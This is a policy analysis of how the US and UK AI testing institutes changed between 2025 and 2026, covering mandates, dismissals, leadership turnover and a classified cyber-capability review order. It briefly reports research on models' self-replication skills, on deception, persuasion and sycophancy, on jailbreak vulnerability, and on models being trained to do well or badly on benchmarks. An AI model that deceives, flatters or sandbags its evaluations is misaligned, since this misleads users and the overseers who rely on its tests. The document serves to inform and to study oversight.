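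A test for censorship differs from one for cyber or biological risks. A cyber test measures whether a model can complete a task, and in a capture-the-flag exercise the model succeeds if it finds a hidden string of text. To test for censorship, an evaluator might ask a model about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, in English and in Chinese, and compare the answers with the Chinese Communist Party's official account. Someone then has to decide whether an evasive answer reflects the party line, ordinary caution or a gap in the training data.

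This is close to the judgement needed to test for political bias. So the administration, which had objected to censorship in the name of national security, gave its own testing office the task of judging content, but only for Chinese models. That task would not cover an American model that gave one-sided answers on a disputed political question.

The words "as appropriate" also let officials decide whether to publish. In August 2026 the committee's Democrats complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

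### Britain's change from safety to security

Britain had made its change nearly four months before Lutnick's. UK AISI began with a wide remit. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Rishi Sunak's government promised to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute's founding paper named societal impacts as one of four priorities for evaluation, alongside misuse, safeguards and loss of control, and put both safety and security in scope.

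The UK AI Safety Institute reported that it then hired Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead its work on societal impacts. In 2024 the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* announced grants for research on protecting society as a whole from the effects of AI. One suggested subject was how to curb fake images and misinformation by acting on the platforms that spread them.

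Peter Kyle, the science secretary in the Labour government that succeeded Sunak's, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory would help assess frontier models. Kyle promised in the release that the institute's work "won't change".

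| Subject | Plans of 2023 and 2024 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Continued |
| Safeguards | Included | Continued |
| Loss of control | Included | Continued |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Part of societal impacts | Continued as Human Influence |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of societal impacts | Removed |
| Privacy harms | Part of societal impacts | Not a listed research area |
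| Crime | Mainly cyber-crime | New criminal misuse team |
| Effects of AI on the economy and infrastructure | Research grants | New programme, Societal Resilience |

Loss of control remained part of the institute's focus, contrary to early press coverage. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on it, and asked its chair, Ian Hogarth, why. But Kyle had already said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. Ten days after those remarks, he wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves (Kyle, 2025).

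Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The founding paper had already included open models in its remit. He added in Munich that Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. The founding paper had committed the institute to making its work available to the world, though it allowed for limits on what the institute could safely share.

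Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit that same week, which led some observers to see Britain as following Washington. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the new name as part of a turn towards American priorities, and Meyer reached a similar conclusion. Although the timing and the language on bias fit this reading, Kyle's warnings about loss of control do not, because JD Vance, the US vice-president, had just told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

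### The dispute over bias and speech

Kyle's main argument, which he made in Munich, was that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not decide what counts as bias. He added that most people would expect such an institute to work on serious security risks, and that those risks were growing. In 2024, models had for the first time shown PhD-level performance on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards.

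A good practical reason to keep a testing office out of arguments about speech is that it needs the cooperation of companies and the support of successive governments, and it could lose both if it ruled that a popular model was politically biased.

But part of testing for bias is ordinary measurement. An evaluator can give a model the same job application under two names, repeat this a thousand times and compare the scores. Evaluators can measure the difference even if politicians disagree about how much is acceptable.

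Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected that the government was abandoning work on risks it had promised to tackle. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Kyle also worried about public trust, but thought security was the way to earn it. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics and feared that decisions about training data would pass to the largest internet platforms.

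Birtwistle also asked who would deal with bias if UK AISI did not. Kyle answered in his letter to Onwurah that his department was addressing it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through work on AI assurance, which is meant to help businesses adopt AI safely. He did not describe either in the letter as testing frontier models before release. The critics were right on this narrower point, because the government had planned for an expert body to look for bias in the most advanced models and named no other body to do it.

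Other critics had different complaints. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) accepted that security needed attention but feared that superficial checks would clear models for military use before they were ready. She argued that frontier models have security flaws of their own and that an adversary could extract sensitive data used to train them. She also wanted evaluations insulated from partnerships with industry. On the day of the renaming, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. A different government unit was responsible for that deal, but UK AISI relies on Anthropic's consent to test its models before release. Bhatti, by contrast, complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the institute was still too preoccupied with risk and should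 have become a centre for putting AI to use.

### How far the work changed

The duties removed from the American mandate had little to do with testing models before release. The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, did not cover discrimination, privacy or the labelling of AI-generated content. Those were mostly subjects for standards and guidance, which other parts of NIST can also produce. NIST's vocabulary does not reliably describe its work. Its general page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*, but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency published before US AISI existed.

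The added duties probably affected the testing more than the deletions did. CAISI took on foreign models, international competition and foreign regulation while its appropriation stayed at $10 million. Testing Chinese models leaves its evaluators less time for American ones, though this may be a sensible use of their time, especially as anyone can download many Chinese models. CAISI continued to cooperate with allies despite the new language about American dominance, and it assessed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities jointly with UK AISI in July 2026.

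In Britain, the change ended a commitment to study bias, but there is less evidence that it ended much testing. The founding paper made bias a priority, and Meyer noted that the institute had invited grant applications on bias in transport and emergency services. Hogarth maintained that its focus had been on security "from the start". If so, Kyle could remove bias from the remit and still say that the work would not change.

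Other research on society expanded. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, written after the renaming, describes Societal Resilience as a new activity for 2025. Its subjects include people's overreliance on AI, job losses that threaten the economy, and the mass spread of AI-generated content. The last of these is close to the old concern with misinformation. The Human Influence researchers study how models persuade and deceive people, and whether users form emotional bonds that leave them open to manipulation. In one experiment, people and chatbots play a game in which a detective questions another player to work out whether that player is lying.

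The AI Security Institute kept these teams under its new remit. It still listed both areas in June 2026, and had published research that April on models' tendency to flatter their users. It also continued its work on loss of control, and built 50 tasks to test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, although the institute had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

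In July 2025, five months after Kyle launched the criminal misuse team, the institute was still advertising for team members in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*. Its researchers already had a basic test. With other government departments, they had written a large set of requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, put them to a range of models, and used another model to grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The test used only text and allowed one attempt per request, so it could not show how much help a criminal might get from a longer conversation.

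## Dismissals and the change in who the office reports to

While the Trump administration was changing the American office's duties in early 2025, the office's staff did not know whether they would keep their jobs. In February, news organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss nearly 500 people. The Commerce Department dismissed 73 in March, and few if any of them seem to have tested AI models. The leadership changes in 2026 were more serious. Three people headed CAISI between April and July, and in the autumn news organisations reported that the White House was taking over some of the supervision of CAISI.

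### Why losing people slows testing faster than losing money

An office that loses part of its budget can usually keep testing for a while by using computing time it has already paid for, postponing contracts and delaying hiring. But when an evaluator leaves, that person's work stops the same day.

Suppose an evaluator has spent a week trying to get a new model to help with a cyber-attack, and the developer plans to release the model in ten days. She knows which prompts nearly worked and which failures came from faults in the test software rather than the model's limits. Her notes will cover only some of this, so if she is dismissed, the colleague who takes over has to work out the rest and may have to repeat much of the week's work before the release. If nobody else has the right skills, the office has to drop that part of the test or report an incomplete result.

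Some of the work also requires a security clearance. An evaluator who checks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may need to know which steps governments consider hardest, and that information is often classified. Few people have both the scientific training and the clearance, and a higher salary does not make the background check much faster. On Epoch AI's index, a new model has taken the lead about every seven weeks. At that rate, if it takes six months to recruit, clear and train a replacement, three or four leading models will come out before the new evaluator is ready.

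Relations with developers also depend partly on individual staff. The testing agreements are between the companies and the office, so they remain in force when someone resigns. But the developer decides how much to share for each test, and an unreleased model without its safeguards is valuable, and dangerous if it leaks. Company engineers are likely to share more with evaluators who have handled such models before, and a new evaluator may need several tests to earn the same trust.

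A government can restore funding it has cut, but the people it dismissed may not come back. That spring, Axios (2025) reported that the government had told some dismissed federal employees to return after Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, realised their work was critical. Technical staff had good reason to refuse, because private companies were eager to hire them.

The damage from dismissals depends on who leaves. An office could lose several administrators and still finish its current tests, but losing its only biologist with a security clearance could halt its biological testing for months.

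### The NIST dismissals of 2025

On the first day of Trump's second term, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets staffing policy for the federal government, suggested that agencies consider firing their "probationary" employees. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), the term covers newly hired civil servants, people who have transferred between agencies and sometimes people promoted into management. Probationary employees are much easier to fire than most federal employees.

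New offices and new fields were therefore at particular risk, even if nobody was targeting them. US AISI was less than 15 months old on the day of the memo, and federal probation usually lasts one or two years, so a large share of its staff were probably still on probation. Many of the government's other AI specialists were recent hires too. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that the Biden White House had reported hiring 250 AI practitioners by October 2024, and that a federal task force planned to hire more than 500 experts in the year to September 2025.

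On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and most of the staff working on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises US semiconductor manufacturing. The CHIPS programme would lose 57 per cent of its incentives staff and 67 per cent of its research and development staff. Axios described US AISI as "gutted". NIST had roughly 3,400 employees, according to Fortune (2025), so the cut would have removed about 15 per cent.

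Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, also gave a figure of up to about 500 dismissals, but reported that officials had not made a final decision on the scope. Some employees had received notice by word of mouth.

On Monday 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 2 per cent of the agency's staff and roughly a seventh of the number in the February reports. Axios's sources said that 42 of the 73 worked in the CHIPS offices and that the group included no technical staff.

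| | February 2025 reports | March 2025 dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| NIST employees | 497 | 73 |
| Share of about 3,400 staff | about 15 per cent | about 2 per cent |
| CHIPS staff | 57 per cent of incentives staff, 67 per cent of research staff | 42 people |
| US AISI staff | no separate figure | no separate figure |

It is not known how many of the 73 dismissed employees worked at US AISI. At most 31 did if the other 42 all worked in the CHIPS offices, but Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) describes those 42 as people NIST had hired under provisions of the CHIPS Act. Those provisions also let NIST recruit scientists and engineers in critical fields of technology, so some of the 42 may have worked outside the CHIPS offices, and more than 31 could have come from the institute.

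The report that no technical staff lost their jobs is more useful, because technical staff test the models. If the report is right, US AISI lost no evaluators in the March dismissals, though it may have lost people who supported them. The evidence is fairly thin, since both Axios and Nextgov relied on unnamed sources.

The legal position was also unsettled. A federal court in California had just ruled that the Office of Personnel Management lacked the authority to order other agencies to fire people. The ruling covered a list of agencies that included the Defense Department and the National Park Service but not NIST. The personnel office then changed its guidance to say clearly that it was not requiring dismissals, and the National Science Foundation began to reinstate people. The Commerce Department went ahead with its dismissals anyway. A dismissed employee told GovExec, Nextgov's sister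 publication, that NIST apparently thought the order did not apply to it.

Some of the best-known warnings about US AISI date from February, when nearly 500 dismissals seemed likely. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios (2025) that losing so many talented technical employees would "gravely undermine" American leadership in AI. The March figures suggest that this loss did not happen, at least not through dismissals. In the same article, a former senior Commerce official said that the administration's dislike of the word "safety" might do little harm at first, but that having less visibility into the world's most powerful models would be dangerous later. That concern would apply even if every evaluator had stayed, because the government had already ended the duty to report on models in development.

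Figures for dismissals also leave out people who resign. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February, and soon afterwards the government left the institute's staff out of the Paris AI summit. Staff who see their director leave and expect to lose their own jobs have good reason to look for other work, even if the dismissals never come. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) mentioned departures from the office but gave no number.

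CAISI still had experienced evaluators more than a year after the dismissals. In July 2026 Transformer reported that many people considered the office's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. The staff included Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. Two people familiar with the office also told Transformer that its testing and research were continuing. These reports are good evidence against the prediction that the office would collapse, but much weaker evidence that the upheaval did no harm, because nobody knows how many tests a more settled office would have completed.

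### Three heads between April and July 2026

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became director of CAISI, which tests Anthropic's models. The White House removed him four days after he started.

The administration has not publicly explained the decision. Transformer attributes it partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. In an August letter to Lutnick, published by the Democrats on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the committee's senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, wrote that "many believe" hostility to Burns's former employer was the cause. Neither account names an official who confirmed this, so the motive is much less well established than the removal.

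A reasonable person could object to Burns's appointment without any hostility to Anthropic. The head of a testing office sees unreleased models from competing companies, and a rival might worry about how a former Anthropic employee would treat its model or Anthropic's. Governments usually require officials to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employers, but a CAISI director who stayed out of every decision about Anthropic would miss a large part of the job. This concern is serious, but it would have been just as serious before the appointment, so it does not explain why the White House acted only after Burns had started.

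The removal probably had little effect on the tests under way that week, but it may have made recruitment harder. The people best qualified to test frontier models often work for the companies that build them. They are less likely to accept the short "tours of duty" that Kratsios wanted if the White House might dismiss them within days because of where they used to work. Christiano's career shows that someone who has worked at a leading AI company can hold a senior post at CAISI, but he came from OpenAI, so his example might not reassure a researcher at Anthropic.

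Chris Fall, an experienced science administrator who had been advising the deputy commerce secretary, took over the same month and left after about three months. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), he had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, worked at the Office of Naval Research, and spent three years as a vice-president at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government.

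Accounts of Fall's departure differ. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed on 20 July that he had resigned, and a department official described his appointment as an interim arrangement from the start. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* notes that the department gave no reason for the resignation. Khanna wrote at the start of his letter that Fall had resigned, but his questions to Lutnick cited press reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall.

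The department's version is plausible. NIST director Arvind Raman had reportedly been assessing candidates for the permanent post for a few weeks, which suggests officials already expected Fall to leave. But an interim head normally stays until a successor is ready, and Fall left before one was. Officials may have planned a short appointment and still wanted him out sooner. There is not enough public evidence to determine whether they did.

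Raman became acting director of CAISI while continuing to run NIST. He is an engineer and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, so he can follow the technical work, but he has limited time for CAISI because it is a very small part of NIST. The arrangement also removes a layer of management. A separate director could ask the director of NIST for staff or computing and object if he refused, but with Raman in both jobs, nobody at that level is responsible only for CAISI.

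In August Khanna cited press reports that a permanent appointment was several weeks away. On 8 November, 16 weeks after the department confirmed Fall's resignation, the Associated Press reported that the office still had no permanent head. The administration had not announced one by late November.

Khanna argued that the vacancy was dangerous because Chinese models were improving quickly. His letter also shows that a vacancy need not stop urgent work, since it quotes the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI and UK AISI published in July, the month Fall left. Evaluators can run a test without a permanent director, particularly when they have partners and an established method. Decisions that commit the office for years, such as hiring a new team or renegotiating access with a reluctant developer, are harder, and an acting head may reasonably leave them for the next director.

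### The White House takes a share of the supervision

The first detailed account of a change in who the office reports to came on 12 October 2026. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story, cited a report by the technology news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to its science adviser, Kratsios, and to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

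Four weeks later the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article did not name. Its sources were two former government officials, who requested anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions.

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI | An unnamed senior Commerce official | Not publicly confirmed |
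| The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House | An unnamed White House official | Not publicly confirmed |
| CAISI officials received a request to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials | White House did not answer specific questions about the centre |
| Cairncross is leaving as national cyber director | Administration officials | Confirmed |
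| Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is filling in for him | An unnamed White House official | Clayton publicly discussed the transition |

The two accounts of the reporting line support each other because they come from different kinds of sources and broadly agree. However, the October account described a plan to move people, while the November account described an informal request that officials could follow while staying at the Commerce Department. The White House may have scaled back the plan or quietly begun to carry it out, or the sources may have described it differently. The administration has not announced a formal transfer.

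An informal arrangement is harder to oversee than a formal one. If the president or the commerce secretary transferred the office by written order, Congress could read the order and question the official in charge. Under an informal one, Lutnick remains responsible on paper while someone in the White House may be giving the instructions. If CAISI then dropped a test or changed a finding, a congressional committee would have trouble finding out who had made the decision, and Lutnick could truthfully say that he had not ordered it.

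Lutnick's reported invitation suggests that the Commerce Department was not simply overruled by the White House. He did not need Congress's approval to share management of the office, just as he had not needed it to rewrite the office's duties. The invitation came around the time Burns was removed, though neither account connects the two events.

The White House's side of the arrangement has also changed. Administration officials announced Cairncross's departure on 19 November, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. He had helped lead the response to Anthropic's Mythos model that spring and had carried out the June executive order on testing. A person familiar with the change told the Journal that Trump supported the firing because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Trump chose Kirsten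 Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, to succeed Cairncross.

Davies cannot run the cyber office until the Senate confirms her, so Clayton is its acting head. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) first reported the arrangement. Clayton already ran the intelligence agencies and chaired the White House's new Super Intelligence Force. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Davies will advise the cyber office in the meantime, and that the White House gave no date for sending her nomination to the Senate.

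If the October plan is in effect and Clayton has inherited Cairncross's part in it, CAISI's senior staff now answer partly to the head of American intelligence. Nobody has confirmed this. The arrangement could help the office with tests that need classified information or facilities, but it could also make publication harder, because intelligence agencies keep most of their work secret to protect their sources and methods. Clayton has called superintelligence a "national security issue" and opposes a pause in AI development, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

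### Prominence or political pressure

People who favour a closer link with the White House argue that CAISI needs influence more than it needs distance from the administration. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the office's leaders closer to the administration's decisions on AI. Transformer's reporting partly supports this argument. Senior officials made major decisions about frontier models in the spring and summer of 2026, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on those decisions, although the office had tested one of the models days earlier. An evaluator who is present when officials make such decisions can at least tell them if they have misread a result.

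Britain is the best example of how a testing office can be close to power without being silenced. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of UK AISI, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. The institute has continued to publish research despite these links to political leaders and the intelligence services. But closeness to power does make an office easier to redirect, as Kyle did when he dropped bias from the institute's remit with a single announcement.

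Some supporters also hope that a higher profile would bring CAISI more money. This argument is weaker, because the White House had asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million well before the October report, while the office still reported through the Commerce Department. Members of Congress who distrust the White House might also be less willing to fund an office it controls directly.

Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. The risk is real because the White House wants AI companies to stay ahead of China, invest in the United States and cooperate with its policies, as well as make safe models. A report that an American model is dangerous could hinder the first two aims. In a dispute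 with a company, officials might instead prefer a report that makes the company's model look worse than it is.

Political pressure of this kind could be very hard to detect from outside. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car crash tests, in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration measures the effect of a collision on dummies and shares the data with the public. A manufacturer or a university could notice if the published figures did not match the crash. CAISI has stopped publishing its model assessments, so outsiders have no results to check. Developers may see their own results, but a company is unlikely to object that the government assessed its model too favorably.

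Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, argued that choosing Clayton and the Pentagon's chief technology officer for the Super Intelligence Force shows that the administration treats model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion. In his view, this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. CAISI's published mandate had already dropped privacy and discrimination in 2025, so a new reporting line would not have started that neglect. But it could make the neglect harder to reverse, because the officials supervising the office would mostly be responsible for security.

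Both sides tend to overstate how independent the office was before. It has never had legal protection from the secretary or the president, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. The White House removed Burns, and the administration stopped the office's reports, months before anyone reported a plan to move its leaders. A direct reporting line would mainly make such interventions easier and more routine, since officials could object during a test instead of waiting for a finished report.

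It would also tie the office to people who may not stay long. David Sacks, the president's first AI czar, and Sriram Krishnan, his senior adviser on AI, both stepped down in 2026. Cairncross was leaving less than six weeks after The Information identified him as one of CAISI's new supervisors. Each successor needs time to learn what the office does and may want it to test something else.

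## The 2026 order that selects models by cyber capability

On 2 June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, a formal say in which AI models the government examines. The first reports that CAISI's staff might answer to them came months later. Section 3 creates a category of "covered frontier models", models whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models qualify.

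The order set up a second way for unreleased models to reach the government, and it does not mention CAISI. It did not cancel CAISI's agreements with five AI companies.

### What section 3 says

The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", set the threshold and design a voluntary framework with developers. The officials involved differ from task to task:

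| Task | Who is responsible | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and design the framework | Treasury; Defense, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director; science adviser; Commerce, through NIST |
| Decide which models are covered | Director of the NSA | National cyber director; science adviser; director of CISA; other Defense officials |

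(CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks and has no connection with CAISI.)

Under the order, NIST advises on the benchmark and the framework but has no listed role in deciding which models are covered. Tom's Hardware overstated NIST's role by describing it as one of the agencies building the benchmark. The director of NIST could ask CAISI's staff to prepare his advice, but the order does not require him to.

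The order leaves some doubt about the NSA director's powers. It tells the departments to determine the threshold, then in the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes this to mean both, and objects that nobody outside the agency could catch a mistake in either the threshold or its application.

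A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, though the order sets no minimum. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early to strengthen their defences. The 30 days are counted back from the planned release to these partners, not to the public, so officials could see a model well over a month before its general release.

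Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that it authorises no mandatory licence or permit for new models. According to Just Security, a legal publication, the administration would have needed a statute to create one lawfully, and the order cites none. Developers cannot refuse designation, but they can refuse the step that follows, handing over access to the model. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), pointed out that the NSA can label a model using a benchmark that its developer can neither see nor contest.

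Some observers think even that choice isn't real. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from opposite sides of American politics, both describe the result as licensing in practice. They base this mostly on the administration's later interventions against particular models, including its use of export controls, rather than on the order's text.

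### Why the NSA, and why only cyber

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST. This makes sense because the NSA knows how skilled attackers work and which weaknesses they look for, and much of that knowledge is secret. If the government published its benchmark, an adversary could learn which attacks American officials can recognise, and a developer could train a model to do well or badly on the benchmark's tasks.

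Outsiders cannot check the NSA's judgement. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She added that developers without security clearance might not learn how their own models were judged. The order provides only for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

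The section sets no test for biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control. Biden's 2023 order named all three, alongside cyber-attacks, in its definition of a dangerous model. The 2026 order doesn't say what officials may test once they have access to a covered model, so they might be able to examine its knowledge of biology as well. But they would not get access through this order to a model with dangerous biological knowledge but mediocre cyber skills.

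The order's narrow scope can be defended on practical grounds. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, and cyber capability is fairly easy to measure because evaluators can check whether a model broke into a test system. Three departments could plausibly build such a benchmark in 60 days. A comparable benchmark for biology would have been much harder, since evaluators must use harmless substitutes for the dangerous task. The order requires the departments to "maintain" the benchmark, so they can make it harder as models improve, but it would still cover only "cyber capabilities".

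The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the technical work would need. The order therefore gives CAISI no new money for advising on the benchmark.

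### How 90 days became 30

An earlier, much stricter version of the order proposed mandatory testing for 90 days, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, which described weeks of conflict over it inside the White House. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not want to impede America's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. He signed the voluntary version 12 days later, without a ceremony.

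His worry had some basis. A 90-day wait is nearly twice the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead, so a foreign competitor that did not have to wait could release a better model in the meantime. A 30-day wait would take up more than half of those seven weeks.

Thirty days is enough for one thorough evaluation if access begins at once, since UK AISI's deepest level of testing takes several weeks. But if evaluators find a serious fault in the fourth week, the developer has only a few days to correct it, and the evaluators have almost no time to test the correction. With 90 days, they could have repeated the whole evaluation. The change from mandatory to voluntary matters more, because a developer that declines gives the government no time to test.

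### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting the speed of adoption first. Most of the new memorandum concerns buying and using AI, but it also assigns several tasks that resemble CAISI's. It does not name CAISI, NIST or the Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary is not among its 15 addressees.

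Three of the tasks in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) overlap with the duties Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025:

- **Test methods.** The NSA and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Lutnick had told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks.
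- **Work with developers.** The departments of Defense and Energy, the NSA and the director of national intelligence were to form partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI, which could include joint red-teaming. CAISI was supposed to be industry's main contact in government.
- **Foreign AI.** The director of national intelligence was to give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. CAISI already compared American models with those of adversaries.

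The memorandum did not take any of these duties away from CAISI, and there are innocent explanations for omitting the office. Military and intelligence agencies need tests that a civilian office cannot run, such as whether a system works on a classified network. The memorandum's definition of the "national security enterprise" also includes any agency with a national security role, which could cover CAISI.

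The omission still weakens CAISI. Developers with limited time now deal with several government bodies, which the memorandum asks to coordinate only "when practicable". If the NSA and CAISI both want a week with the same unreleased model, the NSA can cite an instruction from the president, while CAISI can cite only one from the commerce secretary. The memorandum protects authority that agencies hold under law, but no law sets out CAISI's duties.

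### The framework nobody may read

On Monday 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On Tuesday officials reviewed the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details.

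Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had not announced any agreements. Both could be true if the companies accepted the plan at the meeting without signing anything. There is no official list of participants.

The fullest description of the framework comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. They said it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, models would stay in high-security environments, few employees could use them, and logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

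If this description is right, the framework differs from the order in two ways. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which the order's threshold leaves out, and the framework excludes open models, which section 3 does not. The people who spoke to Axios also said officials had encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Officials would then test nearly the final product, but the company would have less time to change it.

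The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration was still not obliged to publish the framework. Secrecy helps the companies that attended the meetings, because they can plan their release schedules around rules that smaller competitors cannot read.

OpenAI's safety rules show that a developer can publish the definition of a threshold without publishing the test. A model reaches the company's "Critical" cyber level if, with suitable tools and access but no step-by-step human guidance, it can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and invent ways to exploit them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was its first model to meet this definition. OpenAI judges its own models, so its judgment is no substitute for an outside decision, but the NSA could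 publish a similar description and still keep its test tasks secret.

GPT-6 Astra is also the best-documented case of a model going through the new review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The administration has not said whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model, how long officials had it, or whether CAISI took part.

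Pressure to publish the framework has had little effect. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about it, and by 3 September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over how little they had disclosed, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

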